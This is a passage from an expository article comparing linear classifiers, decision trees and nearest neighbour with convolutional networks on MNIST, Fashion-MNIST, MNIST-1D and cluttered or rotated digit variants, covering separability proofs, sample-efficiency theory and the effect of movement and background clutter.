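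The difficulty is in proving a negative. A training algorithm that finds a perfect boundary shows that one exists, but an algorithm that fails might have succeeded if it had run for longer. Hajnal instead wrote the question as a set of inequalities. Let *x*ᵢ be the pixels of image *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be +1 if it shows the first digit and −1 if it shows the second. The two digits are linearly separable if some weights *w* and constant *b* satisfy

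*y*ᵢ(*w·x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every image *i*.

Any positive number could replace the 1 on the right, because if some weights put every image strictly on the correct side, scaling them all up enough makes every total at least that large. A standard solver can either find values that satisfy all the inequalities or establish that none exist, which took less than 25 seconds for each pair in the training set.

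| Images | Separable pairs (of 45) | Digits separable from all the others (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 38 | 0 |
| Training and test sets together | 38 | 0 |
| Test set alone | 45 | 7 |

The seven pairs that no linear boundary can separate in the training set are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. The digits in these pairs form two groups of similar shapes, one of 2, 3, 5 and 8 and the other of 4, 7 and 9. A linear boundary can separate 0, 1 or 6 from any other single digit. Hajnal suggests that 8 is the hardest digit because it appears in three of these pairs, but 3 also appears in three.

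Because of the seven pairs, no linear classifier can label the whole training set correctly. A perfect one would have to give every 4 a higher score for "4" than for "9", and the reverse for every 9. Each score is a weighted sum, so the difference between them is too. That difference would separate the 4s from the 9s, but Hajnal showed that no weighted sum can.

The zeros in the last column don't on their own rule out a perfect linear classifier. Suppose images have a single pixel *x*, which is 0 for dark images, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for bright ones. No single threshold on *x* separates the medium images from both other classes. But if the scores are 0.75 − *x* for dark, 0.5 for medium and *x* − 0.25 for bright, picking the class with the highest score is right every time.

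Linear separability is also a poor guide to accuracy on new images. One strangely written 9 among 12,000 training images can make a pair of digits inseparable, even if a linear boundary classifies all the other images correctly. This is how a linear classifier can score 92.9% on MNIST even though none of the ten digits is linearly separable from the rest.

A classifier can still make errors on a separable pair of digits, because many different boundaries divide the same training images perfectly but can classify new images differently. Hajnal's test on the combined data shows that, for each of the 38 separable pairs, some boundary classifies every training and test image correctly. But a training algorithm doesn't see the test images, so it has no way to tell which boundary that is.

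Perfect separation is especially misleading on small sets, because with *d* pixels a linear boundary can generally divide any *d* + 1 images into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. A pair of digits has about 2,000 images in the test set and about 12,000 in the training set, while several hundred pixels vary from image to image. Perfect separation is therefore much easier on the test set, and Hajnal doesn't treat the separability of seven digits there as conclusive.

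Trying harder to separate the classes in the training images can even reduce test accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues made their pairwise linear SVM's penalty for training mistakes 100 times larger, its test accuracy fell slightly, from 92.9% to 92.6% on MNIST and from 83.9% to 82.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

### The ceiling effect

The accuracy gap can't be larger than the transparent classifier's error rate, because no network can score above 100%. The linear SVM gets 7.1% of MNIST's test images wrong, so its gap can't exceed 7.1 points, and the measured gap is 7.0. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Hajnal cites a group of convolutional networks with 99.91% accuracy, compared with 99.87% for the reference network. Using that group as the reference would widen the gap by 0.04 points.

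Near-perfect scores on MNIST also hide differences between networks. Greydanus complains that a convolutional network and one without convolution both score above 99%, so the dataset can't show how much convolution helps. That was one motive for building MNIST-1D, a harder one-dimensional variant. Other researchers have put MNIST digits on busy backgrounds.

Could the scores be high only because researchers have tuned their models to the same 10,000 test images for decades? Yadav and Bottou could check this, because they also recovered 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators never released. On these, nearest neighbour's error rose from 2.95% to 3.19%, and that of VGG-11, a convolutional network, rose from 0.37% to 0.53%. The gap between them barely changed, going from 2.6 to 2.7 points, so overuse of the test set doesn't explain why it is small. (Yadav and Bottou's nearest neighbour is also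 about two points more accurate than the "about 95%" in the accuracy table, which makes the gap smaller still.)

*Non-neural MNIST benchmarks* concludes that neural networks "aren't a lot better" than much simpler methods on MNIST. That is fair in percentage points, but the difference could matter to someone relying on the results, because the linear classifier makes about 55 times as many mistakes as the best network. If each were used to read five-digit postcodes, and its errors on the five digits were independent, the linear classifier, at 92.9% accuracy per digit, would read 69% of the postcodes correctly, while the best network, at 99.87%, would read 99.4% correctly. The gap would grow from 7 percentage points per digit to 30 per postcode.

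### Does Fashion-MNIST fix the problem?

On Fashion-MNIST, the linear SVM's error is 16.1%, which leaves room for a gap more than twice as large as on MNIST. The measured gap is 13.0 points. But the images are at least as well aligned as MNIST's. Xiao and colleagues trimmed away the plain background, shrank each product image until its longest side was 28 pixels, and centred it on an empty canvas. As in MNIST, this removes most differences in position and size, and there is no background clutter.

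When a single pixel is used to tell two classes apart, the best pixel reaches 90% accuracy for 33 of the 45 pairs on Fashion-MNIST, more than twice as many as on MNIST. Trousers and sneakers are the easiest pair, at 99%. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* points out that, by this measure, Fashion-MNIST is easier than MNIST, the dataset it was supposed to replace for being too easy.

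Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST overall because a few of its classes look very similar. A classifier using only the best single pixel can tell coats from shirts with just 67% accuracy, lower than for any pair of digits. Pullovers have much the same outline as both. To label a shirt correctly, a classifier has to rule out all nine other classes, so it gains little from shirts being easy to tell from sandals.

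People also find these classes confusing. In a crowd-sourced test reported by Xiao and colleagues, three people labelled each of 1,000 test images, and the majority label was right 83.5% of the time, about the same as the linear SVM's 83.9%. People recognise essentially every digit in MNIST, though, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Zalando's in-house fashion experts assigned the correct clothing labels, so some of the volunteers' errors may reflect disagreement over categories such as "coat".

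Deep networks do far better than the volunteers, but adding layers soon stops helping. *Random Erasing* reports errors on Fashion-MNIST of 4.39% for a 20-layer network and 4.40% for a 110-layer network of the same type. The dataset therefore separates linear models from deep networks better than MNIST does, but it is little help in ranking the deep networks. Its products always appear in the same position on a blank background, so the extra 6 points of gap can't come from movement or clutter. Classes that look alike are a more likely cause.

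## What happens when objects move, turn and change shape?

Nearly every object in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is centred and upright, unlike objects in photographs. Changes in position alone are enough to make a linear classifier fail, even with only two classes, no background and no noise.

### A proof on a row of pixels

In a simple example, each image is a row of *d* pixels, with *d* at least five, whose ends are joined so that the last pixel is next to the first. Two pixels are lit (1) and the rest are dark (0). In class A the lit pixels are neighbours, and in class B there is one dark pixel between them. The pair can start at any of the *d* positions, so each class has *d* images. On a row of six, 110000 and 000110 belong to class A, while 101000 and 000101 belong to class B.

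A linear classifier gives pixel *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. An image in class A that starts at pixel *i* scores *w*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ₊₁, and one in class B scores *w*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ₊₂. Over all the positions, each pixel is lit in exactly two images of each class, so the averages are the same:

average score for A = average score for B = 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *d*, where *n* = *d*

If some threshold had every A's score above it and every B's below it, the average score for A would be higher than the average for B. It isn't higher, so no linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. Giving each class its own score doesn't help, for the same reason as with the 4s and 9s in MNIST.

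The linear classifier must get at least a quarter of all the images wrong. In any four neighbouring pixels, the two A images that light 1 and 2 or 3 and 4 together light each pixel once. So do the two B images that light 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. As in the two-by-two example, the two pairs have the same combined score, so at least one of the four images must fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The row has *d* such groups and each image belongs to two of them, so there are 2*d* images and at least *d*/2 errors.

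The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a row with an even number of pixels, weights that alternate between 1 and −1 reach this accuracy. Every A scores 0, half of the Bs score 2 and the other half score −2, so a threshold of 1 correctly classifies all of the As and half of the Bs.

A filter two pixels wide, with both weights equal to 1, solves the problem. Its largest response anywhere on the row is 2 for class A and 1 for class B, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them, however long the row is. The task requires a model that detects the same pattern at every position, but that model can be transparent, since a person can check this one by hand. Scattering transforms use fixed filters to extend the same idea to real images.

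### Why trees and nearest neighbour also suffer

No single pixel on this row helps predict the class, because each pixel is lit equally often in both classes. The usual methods for growing a tree pick whichever check best separates the classes, so there is no basis for choosing the first one. A tree can still classify every image correctly by checking pixels one after another until it finds a lit one, then checking the pixels around it. But it needs separate branches for each position, so a longer row requires a larger tree.

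Nearest neighbour does even worse. Suppose it has stored every image of the row except the one it has to label, an A with pixels 3 and 4 lit. The six closest stored images are equally close, each sharing one lit pixel with it. Two are As (2 and 3, 4 and 5) and four are Bs (1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, and 4 and 6, or 4 and 1 on a row of five), so a vote goes four to two for the wrong class. If the missing image is a B, its six closest images are four As and two Bs, and the vote is wrong again. Voting among the closest images therefore mislabels every image that isn't in the training set.

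Real digits have thick strokes with grey edges, so a digit that moves by one pixel still overlaps with its old position. This overlap helps nearest neighbour handle small shifts, but not shifts much wider than a stroke.

### Cars, planes and Caltech-101

Pinto and colleagues tested how movement affects a linear classifier given more than raw pixels. They built a model of V1, the first area of the primate cortex to process images. The model turns a photograph grey, evens out its local contrast and applies 96 filters, which respond to stripes of 16 orientations and six widths. It then clips the responses to between 0 and 1, evens them out again, and shrinks each filter's output to 30×30 values. PCA compresses the resulting 86,400 numbers, and a linear SVM uses the compressed values to label the image. The filters aren't trained, and the model has no explicit step for recognising an object in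 a new position, size or pose.

On Caltech-101's 102 categories, the V1 model scored 61% with 15 training images per class and 67% with 30. One version also used extra features, including shrunken raw pixels, and it is unclear from the paper which version these figures describe. A linear SVM on raw pixels scored only 17.3%. The V1 model matched or beat five of the leading recognition systems of the time, some of which had extra components for handling movement.

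The researchers concluded that the test was flawed. People had framed most of the photographs deliberately, so the objects didn't appear at random positions, and the backgrounds were often related to the category. The researchers then made a test that looks much easier, with only two categories, cars and planes, and a handful of specific objects in each. They rendered the objects from 3D models so they could control how much the position, size and pose varied. They chose these settings at random, using a wider range for each harder level.

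The V1 model did well when there was little variation, but its accuracy fell quickly as the variation grew and eventually reached 50%, the same as guessing. The main test used 100 training images per category, and using 1,530 instead raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points at the fourth level of variation, on a background of random noise. When the researchers added boats and animals, accuracy fell slightly faster with each extra category.

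This is strong evidence that variation can matter more than the number of classes. The same model got two thirds of the images right with 102 classes and did no better than chance with two. The comparison within the cars and planes is also controlled, since the objects stayed the same while their range of movement grew. But position, size and pose all varied together, so we can't tell which of them lowered accuracy.

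The experiment doesn't measure the accuracy gap directly either, because the researchers didn't try raw pixels or a deep network on the cars and planes. A linear classifier on raw pixels would probably do no better than the V1 model, which started with useful features. Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) provide some evidence about networks in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*. They generated thousands of three-layer networks with random settings, let the filters adapt to unlabeled video, and tested each network on cars and planes that varied in position, size, view and background.

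The best of 2,500 networks trained on clips from the television series *Law and Order* scored above 80%, and the top five consistently beat the V1 model. So the task could be solved without a modern network. Choosing the best of thousands of networks by their scores on one test exaggerates their accuracy on that test, but these networks also did well on new cars and planes, on boats and animals, and on faces. Other networks from the same family scored no better than chance, so several layers of filters weren't enough by themselves.

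### Which kinds of movement are hardest?

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree*, separated the kinds of movement that the cars-and-planes test had mixed. They rendered images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, using about 16 3D models of each. At the hardest of four levels, position and size varied by up to 60% in either direction, and the objects turned by up to 90 degrees, both within the picture and in depth, which shows the viewer another side of the object.

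The researchers tested 89 people, who saw each image for a fraction of a second. They also tested AlexNet and a 19-layer network, both trained on ImageNet, by training a linear SVM on the features from each network's last convolutional layer. In the main experiments, they held one kind of variation fixed and let the other three vary. If the task became much easier, the fixed kind must have caused much of the difficulty.

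Rotation in depth was by far the hardest for both people and networks, followed by changes in size, rotation within the picture and position. On natural backgrounds at the hardest level, people's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher without rotation in depth than with all four kinds of variation. Keeping the objects centred made little difference. When only one kind of variation was present, both networks scored close to 100% at every level and handled changes in position perfectly.

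This ranking probably doesn't apply to classifiers that use raw pixels, which Kheradpisheh and colleagues didn't test. Changes in position barely reduce a convolutional network's accuracy because it applies the same filters everywhere, while a linear classifier has to use different weights for each position. Position may therefore be one of the largest contributors to the accuracy gap. Rotation in depth reduces the network's accuracy too, so the gap includes only part of the accuracy that a pixel classifier loses to rotation.

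The ranking also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. There is no natural way to compare the size of a 60% change in an object's position with that of a 90-degree turn. The researchers also limited position and size so that the whole object always fitted in the frame.

### MNIST-1D: digits that move

MNIST-1D provides a side-by-side comparison of linear and deep models, which is missing for the cars and planes. Greydanus built this dataset from ten hand-drawn patterns, one for each digit, with 12 values each. A program adds 36 to 60 points to a pattern, shifts it by a random amount, changes its scale, and adds noise and a slope that imitates slant. It then smooths the result and reduces it to 40 points. The dataset has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

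The table gives test accuracy in per cent. A fully connected network has hidden layers but no convolution, so each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every input. A recurrent network reads the points one after another. The shuffled version puts the 40 points of every example in the same scrambled order.

| Model | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 | 32 | 32 |
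| Fully connected network | over 99 | 68 | 68 |
| Convolutional network | over 99 | 94 | 56 |
| Recurrent network | over 99 | 91 | 57 |
| Human expert | – | 96 | about 30 |

The accuracy gap between logistic regression and the convolutional network is about 5 points on MNIST and 62 on MNIST-1D. The MNIST-1D gap is larger than the 56 points on CIFAR-10, although MNIST-1D has only 40 values per example, ten classes and no photographs. A large gap therefore doesn't require colour, high resolution or many classes. Hidden layers account for 36 of the 62 points, and convolution adds the other 26.

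The convolutional network's advantage comes from using the order of the points. Shuffling them doesn't affect the accuracy of logistic regression or the fully connected network, because neither takes account of which points are neighbours. But it lowers the convolutional network's accuracy by 38 percentage points, to below that of the fully connected network, because the convolutional filters detect patterns in neighbouring points and shuffling leaves neighbours unrelated.

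Movement's share of the gap is less certain because the program changes shift, scale, noise and slant together, unlike the version of MNIST that only rotates the digits. Greydanus's code has a setting for the maximum shift, which would be easy to vary alone, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The training set is also much smaller than MNIST's, which has 15 times as many examples. This probably isn't what limits logistic regression, which fits only 410 parameters (40 weights and a constant for each of ten classes) to 4,000 examples. The fully connected network has many more weights, so its 68% accuracy might well rise with more data.

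In *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and added three newer convolutional designs. They trained each model for 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 steps. Logistic regression came last each time and barely improved with longer training, which supports the view that the model itself limits its accuracy. The fully connected network ranked just above it, followed by the original convolutional and recurrent networks. The newer designs did best, and the top ones matched or beat the human expert.

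The replication confirms the ranking of the models but not their exact scores, because Beebe and colleagues show their own results only in charts and the percentages in their text are Greydanus's. Logistic regression and the fully connected network scored the same after shuffling as before, although Beebe and colleagues mistakenly write that shuffling reduced accuracy for all the models.

Nearest neighbour has no published score on MNIST-1D, but there is a hint that it would score poorly. Greydanus mapped MNIST and MNIST-1D with t-SNE, which places similar examples close together. According to Beebe and colleagues, MNIST forms ten distinct clusters, one for each digit, while MNIST-1D's classes are scattered.

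### How many more examples does a model need?

A fully connected network can in principle represent anything that a convolutional one can, but it has to learn from data a separate copy of each filter for every position. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) worked out how much data this takes for the same two classes on the circular row of pixels.

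The result applies to any training method that ignores the order of the pixels, meaning that shuffling all the training and test images in the same way doesn't change its predictions. On a row of *d* pixels, such a method needs at least *d*/10 random training examples to bring its expected error down to 25%, which is at least 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels. A two-layer convolutional network trained on eight examples has at least a 99% chance of making no mistakes, however long the row is.

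The convolutional network needs so few examples because its output doesn't depend on where the pair is. One example of each class is enough, and the other six only make it very likely that both classes are included.

The proof for the other methods relies on swapping two pixels. Suppose that pixels 8 and 9 are dark in every training image, and that pixels 7 and 8 are lit in the test image, which puts it in class A. Swapping pixels 8 and 9 leaves the training images unchanged, but produces a test image with pixels 7 and 9 lit, which belongs to class B. A method that ignores pixel order has to treat the two test images the same way, so it can't reliably classify both correctly. When there are few training examples, most pairs of pixels are dark in all of them.

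Fully connected networks meet the condition if their starting weights are random and independent and they use a standard training algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam. Logistic regression and nearest neighbour also meet it, as do decision trees that break ties at random. Because *d*/10 is a lower bound, that many examples may not be enough, and no number of examples would get a linear classifier past 75% on this row.

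Li and colleagues also proved a much larger difference on another task, in which the inputs are random numbers and the label depends on whether the squares of the first half add up to more than those of the second half. A fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the input's length, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number. This result requires the stronger condition that rotating all the inputs together does not change the predictions, which rules out Adam.

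Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that nothing moves in that second task, so it reveals little about objects in photographs. They proposed a task closer to real images. Each image has *k* patches of *d* pixels. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. Random noise covers the whole image.

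They compared three kinds of network with one hidden layer. A locally connected network looks at one patch at a time, like a convolutional network, but learns a separate filter for each patch. For a given level of noise, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed grows as follows:

| Network | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least *k*²*d* |
| Locally connected | at least *kd*, at most *k*(*k* + *d*) |
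| Convolutional | at most *k* + *d* |

With more positions, the fully connected network needs more training examples both to learn which pixels form a patch and to learn the pattern separately in each patch. If *d* is 16 and the number of patches doubles from 16 to 32, the minimum number of examples for the fully connected network quadruples, while the maximum for the convolutional network rises by only half.

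These bounds also assume that the pattern always fits exactly into one of the patches, and that the convolutional and locally connected networks are given the patch locations. The upper bounds apply to a simplified two-step training procedure. Real objects don't line up with a grid, so the formulas are a guide to how the need for data grows but can't be used to calculate it for CIFAR-10.

A linear classifier can beat chance on this task, unlike on many of the images in the circular row, because the negative of a pattern has the opposite score. It does best with a copy of the pattern's weights in every patch. It then picks up the pattern wherever it is, along with the noise from all *k* patches. Suppose the pattern has length 1 (its squared values add up to 1) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel. If the pattern always appeared in the same patch, a linear classifier could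 reach 98% accuracy. With 16 possible patches, it can reach at most 69%, even with unlimited training data.

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds that, in the simplest case, a convolutional network, which uses the same filter at every position, learns exactly *P* times as fast as a locally connected one, which has a separate filter for each of the *P* positions. This is because each training image improves the shared filter from all *P* positions, while each separate filter learns only from its own. The result assumes that the contents of different positions are uncorrelated, but neighbouring areas of photographs tend to look alike.

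Greydanus compared convolutional networks with and without pooling on MNIST-1D, and the results broadly fit the theory. Pooling helped when there were few training examples, but not when there were many. With enough data, a network can learn to tolerate movement without pooling.

### Variety of shape within a class

Objects of the same class also differ in shape, which is a separate problem from movement. A linear classifier has only one weight image for "horse", but some horses face left and others face right. If the weights increase the score for a head on the left, the classifier misses horses that face right. If they increase it for a head on either side, a horse with two heads gets the highest score.

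Suppose one pixel is bright when there is a head or tassel on the left, and another when there is one on the right. A horse facing left brightens only the first pixel, and a horse facing right brightens only the second. A rug with a tassel at both ends brightens both, and a plain rug brightens neither. Adding the pixel values of the two horses gives the same result as adding those of the two rugs, so again no weighted sum of these two pixels can separate horses from rugs, though other pixels might help in a real photograph.

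A single filter that slides across the image can find the same pattern in a new place, but shifting a horse that faces left never produces one that faces right or one lying down. The network needs several filters, and later layers that treat any of their patterns as evidence for a horse. It has to learn these from examples, because nothing in convolution links the two directions.

Decision trees and nearest neighbour handle varied shapes better than a linear classifier does, because they don't need to describe a class with a single template. A tree can have separate end points for the two kinds of horse, and nearest neighbour can store examples of both. But they have trouble when position varies as well as shape. If horses had five typical shapes and each could appear in 20 places, nearest neighbour might need examples of all 100 combinations, whereas a convolutional network could learn five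 patterns and look for each of them everywhere.

The experiments on movement don't show how much variety of shape adds to the accuracy gap. The V1 model fell to chance even though the cars and planes came from only a handful of models per category, so changes in position, size and pose can ruin a classifier's accuracy without much variety of shape. At the easiest level in Kheradpisheh and colleagues' experiments, the objects hardly moved but came from about 16 models per category, and AlexNet easily classified them accurately. The researchers didn't test a raw-pixel classifier on those images, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from shape alone.

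## How much does background clutter matter?

When researchers put pieces of photographs behind MNIST's digits, a linear classifier makes almost three times as many mistakes, and its accuracy gap with a small convolutional network grows from 8 to 21 percentage points. Rotating the digits by random angles has a larger effect, widening the gap to 42 points.

### Why background pixels disturb a weighted sum

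A linear classifier adds up a contribution from every pixel, including those that don't belong to the object. The pixels around an MNIST digit are all 0, so they contribute nothing. When the background is busy, its pixels contribute an amount that varies from image to image and is unrelated to the class.

Suppose the brightness of each background pixel has variance σ², and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between pixels *i* and *j*. The variance of the background's total contribution to the score is then

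σ² × (sum of *w*ᵢ² over all pixels + sum of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼρᵢⱼ over all *i* ≠ *j*).

If the pixels vary independently, every ρᵢⱼ is 0 and only the first sum remains. If neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, and their weights have the same sign, the second sum is positive and can be far larger than the first.

For example, suppose a classifier separates 4s from 9s, and on a blank background every 9 scores 3 above the threshold and every 4 scores 3 below it. Suppose also that 400 pixels around the digit now have independent random brightnesses between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and that each pixel has a weight of 0.2 or −0.2. The background's contribution to the score then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.29 × √400, or about 1.2. Even with the threshold adjusted for the average background, the classifier gets about 0.5% of the digits wrong.

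Suppose the same 400 pixels form 16 blocks of 25, with one brightness and one weight per block. Each pixel varies exactly as much as before, but the 25 contributions in a block now rise and fall together. The standard deviation is therefore five times as large, at 5.8, and the classifier gets 30% of the digits wrong.

The harm from a smooth background depends on the weights. If half the weights in a block were positive and half negative, the block's contributions would cancel completely and the background would do no harm. But pen strokes are also several pixels wide, so weights that cancel a smooth background also cancel some of the ink. Algebra alone doesn't show whether smooth backgrounds are worse than random ones in practice.

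Nearest neighbour has a similar problem, because a stored image of the wrong digit can easily be the closest one if its background happens to match. If two stored digits have the same amount of ink, but one overlaps with the new digit in 30 fewer pixels, that digit's squared distance from the new one is larger by 60 on a black background. On random noise it is larger by only 15 on average, because ink differs less from noise than from black. Chance differences between two backgrounds of 600 pixels change the squared distance by about 5 (one standard deviation) if the pixels are independent, and by about 24 if they come in blocks of 25.

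More stored examples would help, but LeCun (2006) argued that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways in which images vary, which include background texture and clutter among many others.

### Digits with noise and photographs behind them

The best-known test of clutter is by Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*. They made four altered versions of MNIST, keeping the 28×28 format and the ten classes:

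- digits turned by a random angle, anywhere in the full circle
- digits on random noise, with each background pixel anywhere from black to white
- digits on patches cut from 20 black-and-white photographs, leaving out patches with little texture
- digits both turned and placed on photograph patches

Each version has 10,000 training images, 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing. The researchers compared several models, including a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, which scores a new image by its similarity to stored training images. This similarity falls with distance along a bell curve. Their main deep model was a deep belief network with three hidden layers and no convolution. Each layer first learns, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below. Training with labels then adjusts the whole network.

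The table gives test error in per cent. Larochelle and colleagues later regenerated the two rotated sets to fix a fault in the original images. *An Empirical Evaluation of Four Algorithms for Multi-Class Classification* (Li, 2010) lists the corrected results.

| Digits | Gaussian SVM | Network with one hidden layer | Deep belief network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.11 |
| Rotated | 10.38 | 17.62 | 12.30 |
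| Rotated, corrected | 11.11 | 18.11 | 10.30 |
| Random noise | 14.58 | 20.04 | 6.73 |
| Photograph patches | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.31 |
| Rotated, with patches | 32.62 | 42.17 | 28.51 |
| Rotated, with patches, corrected | 55.18 | 62.16 | 47.39 |

The SVM and the deep belief network were equally accurate on plain digits. Rotating the digits made both less accurate but left them almost equal, while the SVM fell 8 points behind on backgrounds of random noise and 6 points behind on backgrounds of photograph patches. Larochelle and colleagues suggest that rotation did not put the SVM behind because only the angle changes and the training set covers the angles well. With about 1,000 examples of each digit at random angles, there is usually a stored image with a similar shape and angle. A noisy background consists of hundreds of independent pixel values, so no stored image will have a similar one.

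The SVM has few layers, but each of its decisions is a weighted vote among many stored images, which hardly anyone could follow by hand. These results therefore don't show how clutter affects transparent classifiers in general.

The results also don't show that depth helps against clutter. A deep belief network with just one hidden layer had an error of 16.15% on photograph patches, as good as the one with three. Another three-layer network, trained by a different method, had an error of 23.00%, slightly worse than the SVM. In a later paper, Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues changed only how a three-layer network's first stage models pixel values, and its error on the same set ranged from 14.34% to 21.36%. That 7-point spread is larger than the 6-point gap between the SVM and the deep belief network.

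Deep networks of this period even did worse than the SVM on harder images. In preliminary tests on shrunken images from NORB, a dataset of photographed toys with varied lighting, viewpoints and backgrounds, Larochelle and colleagues got an error of 51.6% with the deep belief network and 43.6% with the SVM. They attribute this to the size of the deep models, which barely fitted in memory.

### The gap for a linear classifier

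A linear classifier and a convolutional network, both trained on the same five sets of digits, offer a closer match to the comparison between transparent and deep classifiers. Li (2017), in *Tunable GMM Kernels*, trained a linear SVM on 12,000 images from each set. Larsson (2017), in *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained a three-layer convolutional network on 10,000. The last column uses the probit scale, which stretches differences near 100% accuracy.

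| Digits | Linear error (%) | Convolutional error (%) | Gap in points | Error ratio | Gap on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.0 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Random noise | 21.1 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Photograph patches | 29.3 | 8.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Rotated | 52.0 | 10.4 | 41.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Rotated, with patches | 68.6 | 31.9 | 36.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Rotation hurts the linear classifier more than any other single change, although it hardly separated the Gaussian SVM from the deep belief network. The linear classifier has only one set of weights per digit, which has to work for every angle. Rotation adds 33 points to the gap, compared with 9 for random noise and 13 for photograph patches.

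The rotated figures depend on how the network is trained. When Larsson added randomly rotated copies of the training digits, the network's error fell to 4.0% on rotated digits and to 19.2% on rotated digits with patches. The gaps are then 48 and 49 points, so adding patches to rotated digits barely widens the gap in points. Networks designed to recognise a pattern at any angle have even lower error. HyperAI's leaderboard *Rotated Mnist On Rotated Mnist 1* lists errors of 0.59% to 0.71%, which would put the gap on rotated digits at about 51 points.

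On the probit scale, clutter barely widens the gap. Both models lose a similar amount, but the network starts so close to perfect that its accuracy drops by only a few percentage points. Rotation does widen the gap on this scale, from 0.8 to 1.3. One could reasonably argue that clutter makes the task harder for both models, while rotation is a particular weakness of linear models. The extra 13 mistakes per hundred images still matter to someone choosing between the two models.

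Clutter also makes the network need more data. With 100 training images per digit instead of 1,000, Larsson's network had an error of 4.7% on plain digits and 17.1% on digits over photograph patches. With ten per digit, its error over patches was 34.2%, not far from the 29.3% of the linear classifier, which was trained on 120 times as many images.

### Smooth backgrounds against random ones

In both tables, photograph patches reduced every model's accuracy more than random noise did. The patches are smoother than noise, but they also differ in contrast and content. To isolate the effect of smoothness, Larochelle and colleagues made six more sets of digits on artificial noise. Each background mixes independent noise with smooth noise, in which nearby pixels have similar brightness. Only the proportions differ between sets, and the brightness of a single pixel varies by the same amount in all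 six.

Their Gaussian SVM and both three-layer networks made more errors as the background became smoother, and the networks' advantage over the SVM shrank. Li tested boosted trees on the same sets in the 2010 paper, and later ran linear and Gaussian SVMs on them. Boosted trees are a large collection of small decision trees, each grown to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. The table gives test error in per cent.

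| Share of smooth noise | Linear SVM | Gaussian SVM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3 | 14.7 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 27.8 | 21.3 | 11.4 |
| 40% | 31.6 | 24.7 | 11.9 |
| 60% | 34.9 | 28.3 | 11.9 |
| 80% | 38.0 | 30.9 | 11.9 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.2 | 11.7 |

Smoothness alone nearly doubles the linear classifier's error. The variance formula predicts this when neighbouring weights mostly share a sign, and the result shows that training doesn't find weights that cancel the background and preserve the digit. The first 20% of smooth noise increases the error more than any later step.

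The boosted trees' error hardly changes, and the difference between 10.1% and 11.7% could be chance because each test set had only 2,000 images. They also did well on photograph patches, where Li's best version had an error of 8.54%, close to the convolutional network's 8.0%. On random noise its error was 9.45%, about twice the network's. These models aren't transparent, since they can contain tens of thousands of trees. But they work on raw pixels without information about which pixels are neighbours, so a model can handle this kind of clutter without convolution.

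The likely reason is that trees compare pixels with thresholds. Suppose ink always has a brightness of 1 and the background is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1. An ink pixel is then 0.5 brighter than the average background pixel, or 1.7 standard deviations. Replacing every pixel with 1 if it is brighter than 0.95 and with 0 otherwise raises the average difference to 0.95, or 4.4 standard deviations, because only one background pixel in 20 passes the threshold. A weighted sum of the original pixels can't apply a threshold, because doubling a pixel's brightness always doubles its contribution.

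Another of Li's experiments fits this explanation. It measured the similarity of two images by comparing them pixel by pixel and dividing the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Raising the pixel values to an adjustable power first cut the error from 19.2% to 10.5% on digits with photograph patches behind them, but only from 3.8% to 3.6% on plain digits. A high power darkens mid-greys much more than white, but the paper's tables don't give the power that worked best.

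If that is right, these digits make clutter seem easier to handle than it is in photographs, where the object is rarely the brightest thing in view. Another task by Larochelle and colleagues, classifying rectangles as tall or wide, removes the brightness clue. When the rectangle was a white outline on black, the Gaussian SVM had an error of 2.2% and the deep belief network 2.6%. When the rectangle and its background were both photograph patches, the errors were 24.0% and 22.5%, even with ten times as many training images. Clutter raised both errors by 20 to 22 points and left the deep network 1.5 points ahead. A modern convolutional network would probably do much better, since it can detect straight edges anywhere in the image.

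### From MNIST to SVHN

MNIST and SVHN are well suited to comparison because they share ten classes. The reference network is only about 2 percentage points less accurate on SVHN's street photographs than on MNIST, so any large difference between the two datasets' accuracy gaps would have to come from the transparent classifier's accuracy.

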